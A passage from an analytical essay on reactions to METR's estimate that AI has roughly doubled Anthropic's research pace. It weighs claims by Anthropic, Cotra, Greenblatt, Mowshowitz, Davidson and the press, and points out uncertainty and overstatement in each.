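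The order of events doesn't show that METR's assessment caused the change. Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to make its redactions, so it knew METR's findings earlier than the public did. It also had its own data and forecasts, including some that METR couldn't describe.

A small change in the evidence could have been enough to meet the threshold. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the company wouldn't yet expect a doubling, because an acceleration of 1.9 with METR's interval gives about a 40% chance of exceeding 2. If it forecast that its next models would raise the pace by another 10%, to 2.09, the chance would be about 64%. The policy doesn't define "expect" numerically, which leaves the company a lot of freedom to decide when it has met the threshold.

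Declaring the threshold met was the sounder response to this uncertainty. A company that relied on observation alone might never learn whether a doubling had occurred, partly because its models are becoming too capable for its benchmarks to measure. The earlier wording is harder to defend. If Anthropic thought a doubling was imminent, it already expected one, which was enough to meet the threshold, yet the word "may" suggests that it was still unsure.

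Companies also have incentives that can affect what they say in share filings. They can face legal trouble for leaving out serious risks, and rapid progress may attract investors. Both are reasons to disclose a threshold early. But Anthropic would have had a reason to delay if it had wanted to avoid the obligations that come with the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which of these considerations, if any, mattered.

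Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, said on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could help other labs go faster.

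McCandlish had access to the hidden evidence, so his agreement has some value, but it isn't independent confirmation because METR had drawn on the same company's data and staff. His statement about uncertainty was more accurate than "not yet by a factor of 2", but he gave no range that anyone could later compare with the truth. Redwood Research had earlier made a more useful request, asking Anthropic to publish precise estimates from the company and from key individuals, with reasons, even if it had to redact some of them.

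### Cotra and the size of the speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

METR's published figures make an *observed* doubling about as likely as not, which doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The conclusion is more reasonable under the policy's wording, because METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, and someone with an estimate near 2 could well expect a doubling soon. Cotra's agreement with her colleagues adds little weight to their estimate, though, since she was relying on it.

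She also worked out how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers:

- AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement must more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the increase at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.
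- Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace takes still more. This brings the estimate to about 10 times.

The arithmetic is sound if the assumptions hold, but it greatly magnifies the uncertainty in METR's figure. Suppose algorithms used to account for 60% of progress. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, researchers would have to work about 3.4 times as fast to produce an overall acceleration of 1.5, the low end of METR's interval, and 16 times as fast to produce 2.8, the high end.

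Cotra described the result as very uncertain, but found that it matched staff reports of a twelvefold speed-up surprisingly well. That match is weak evidence, because staff voted with emoji in informal polls and METR treated their answers as very loose. Staff can also work much faster without the company's models improving nearly as fast, because an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for computing power.

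### Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and Davidson

Other readers revised their views by very different amounts, partly because they had started with different expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used in the earlier calculation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) His whole range lies below METR's interval but falls within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that comes from changing the analysis.

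Greenblatt's forecast may also have covered only the part of the speed-up due to AI. If 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, the comparable figure is about 1.7, which is still far above 1.3, so a substantial revision was reasonable. The forecast looks too low, but stating it as a range was good practice because it lets other people see how large the error was and lets Greenblatt learn from it.

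The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his view only slightly. Anyone who had followed the figures in Anthropic's recent system cards also had little reason to change their view much. One in September gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and another gave about 1.7. METR's 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the error.

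Other parts of his response are less convincing. Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but it was METR's judgement of what wouldn't surprise it. He also inferred that METR was hinting at a stronger case in the redacted material, despite its warning that much of this had several interpretations. And he argued that anyone making a major revision must have made a mistake before, but new evidence sometimes moves even a careful forecaster a long way. Someone with a well-supported estimate of 1.2 should revise it a lot when evaluators report back after eleven weeks with private data.

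He did support having Congress subpoena the full, unredacted assessment. Officials could then weigh the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

The new estimate made Tom Davidson much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). The second outcome requires AI to keep improving AI even if computing power stops growing.

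Davidson divided that process into three steps: better models do more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thought the evidence was strongest for the first step. A doubling from extra work also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power was already holding research back, though one could still do so later. If AI wasn't the main cause of the faster progress, he argued, then the third step must be stronger than he had thought, because research was producing more improvement for the same effort. His reasoning is careful, but it takes the doubling as given. A reader who thinks 1.4 is the better figure should revise their view of each step by less.

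### What the press reported

The Associated Press story that Scripps News carried left out the range and presented a finding about well-specified tasks as one about development in general. The headline of Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) was more careful, limiting the acceleration to "tests" and mentioning that the company had restricted the evidence, but it gave the 1.9 without its interval.

Lorica did report the range, along with the lower figure for all developers and the redactions, and still considered the central finding significant. He concluded that AI appeared to be helping researchers build better AI faster. METR's range supports this conclusion better than it supports any claim about the threshold, because every value from 1.1 to 2.9 is an acceleration but many are below 2. At the bottom of the range, though, factors other than AI could explain the whole increase.
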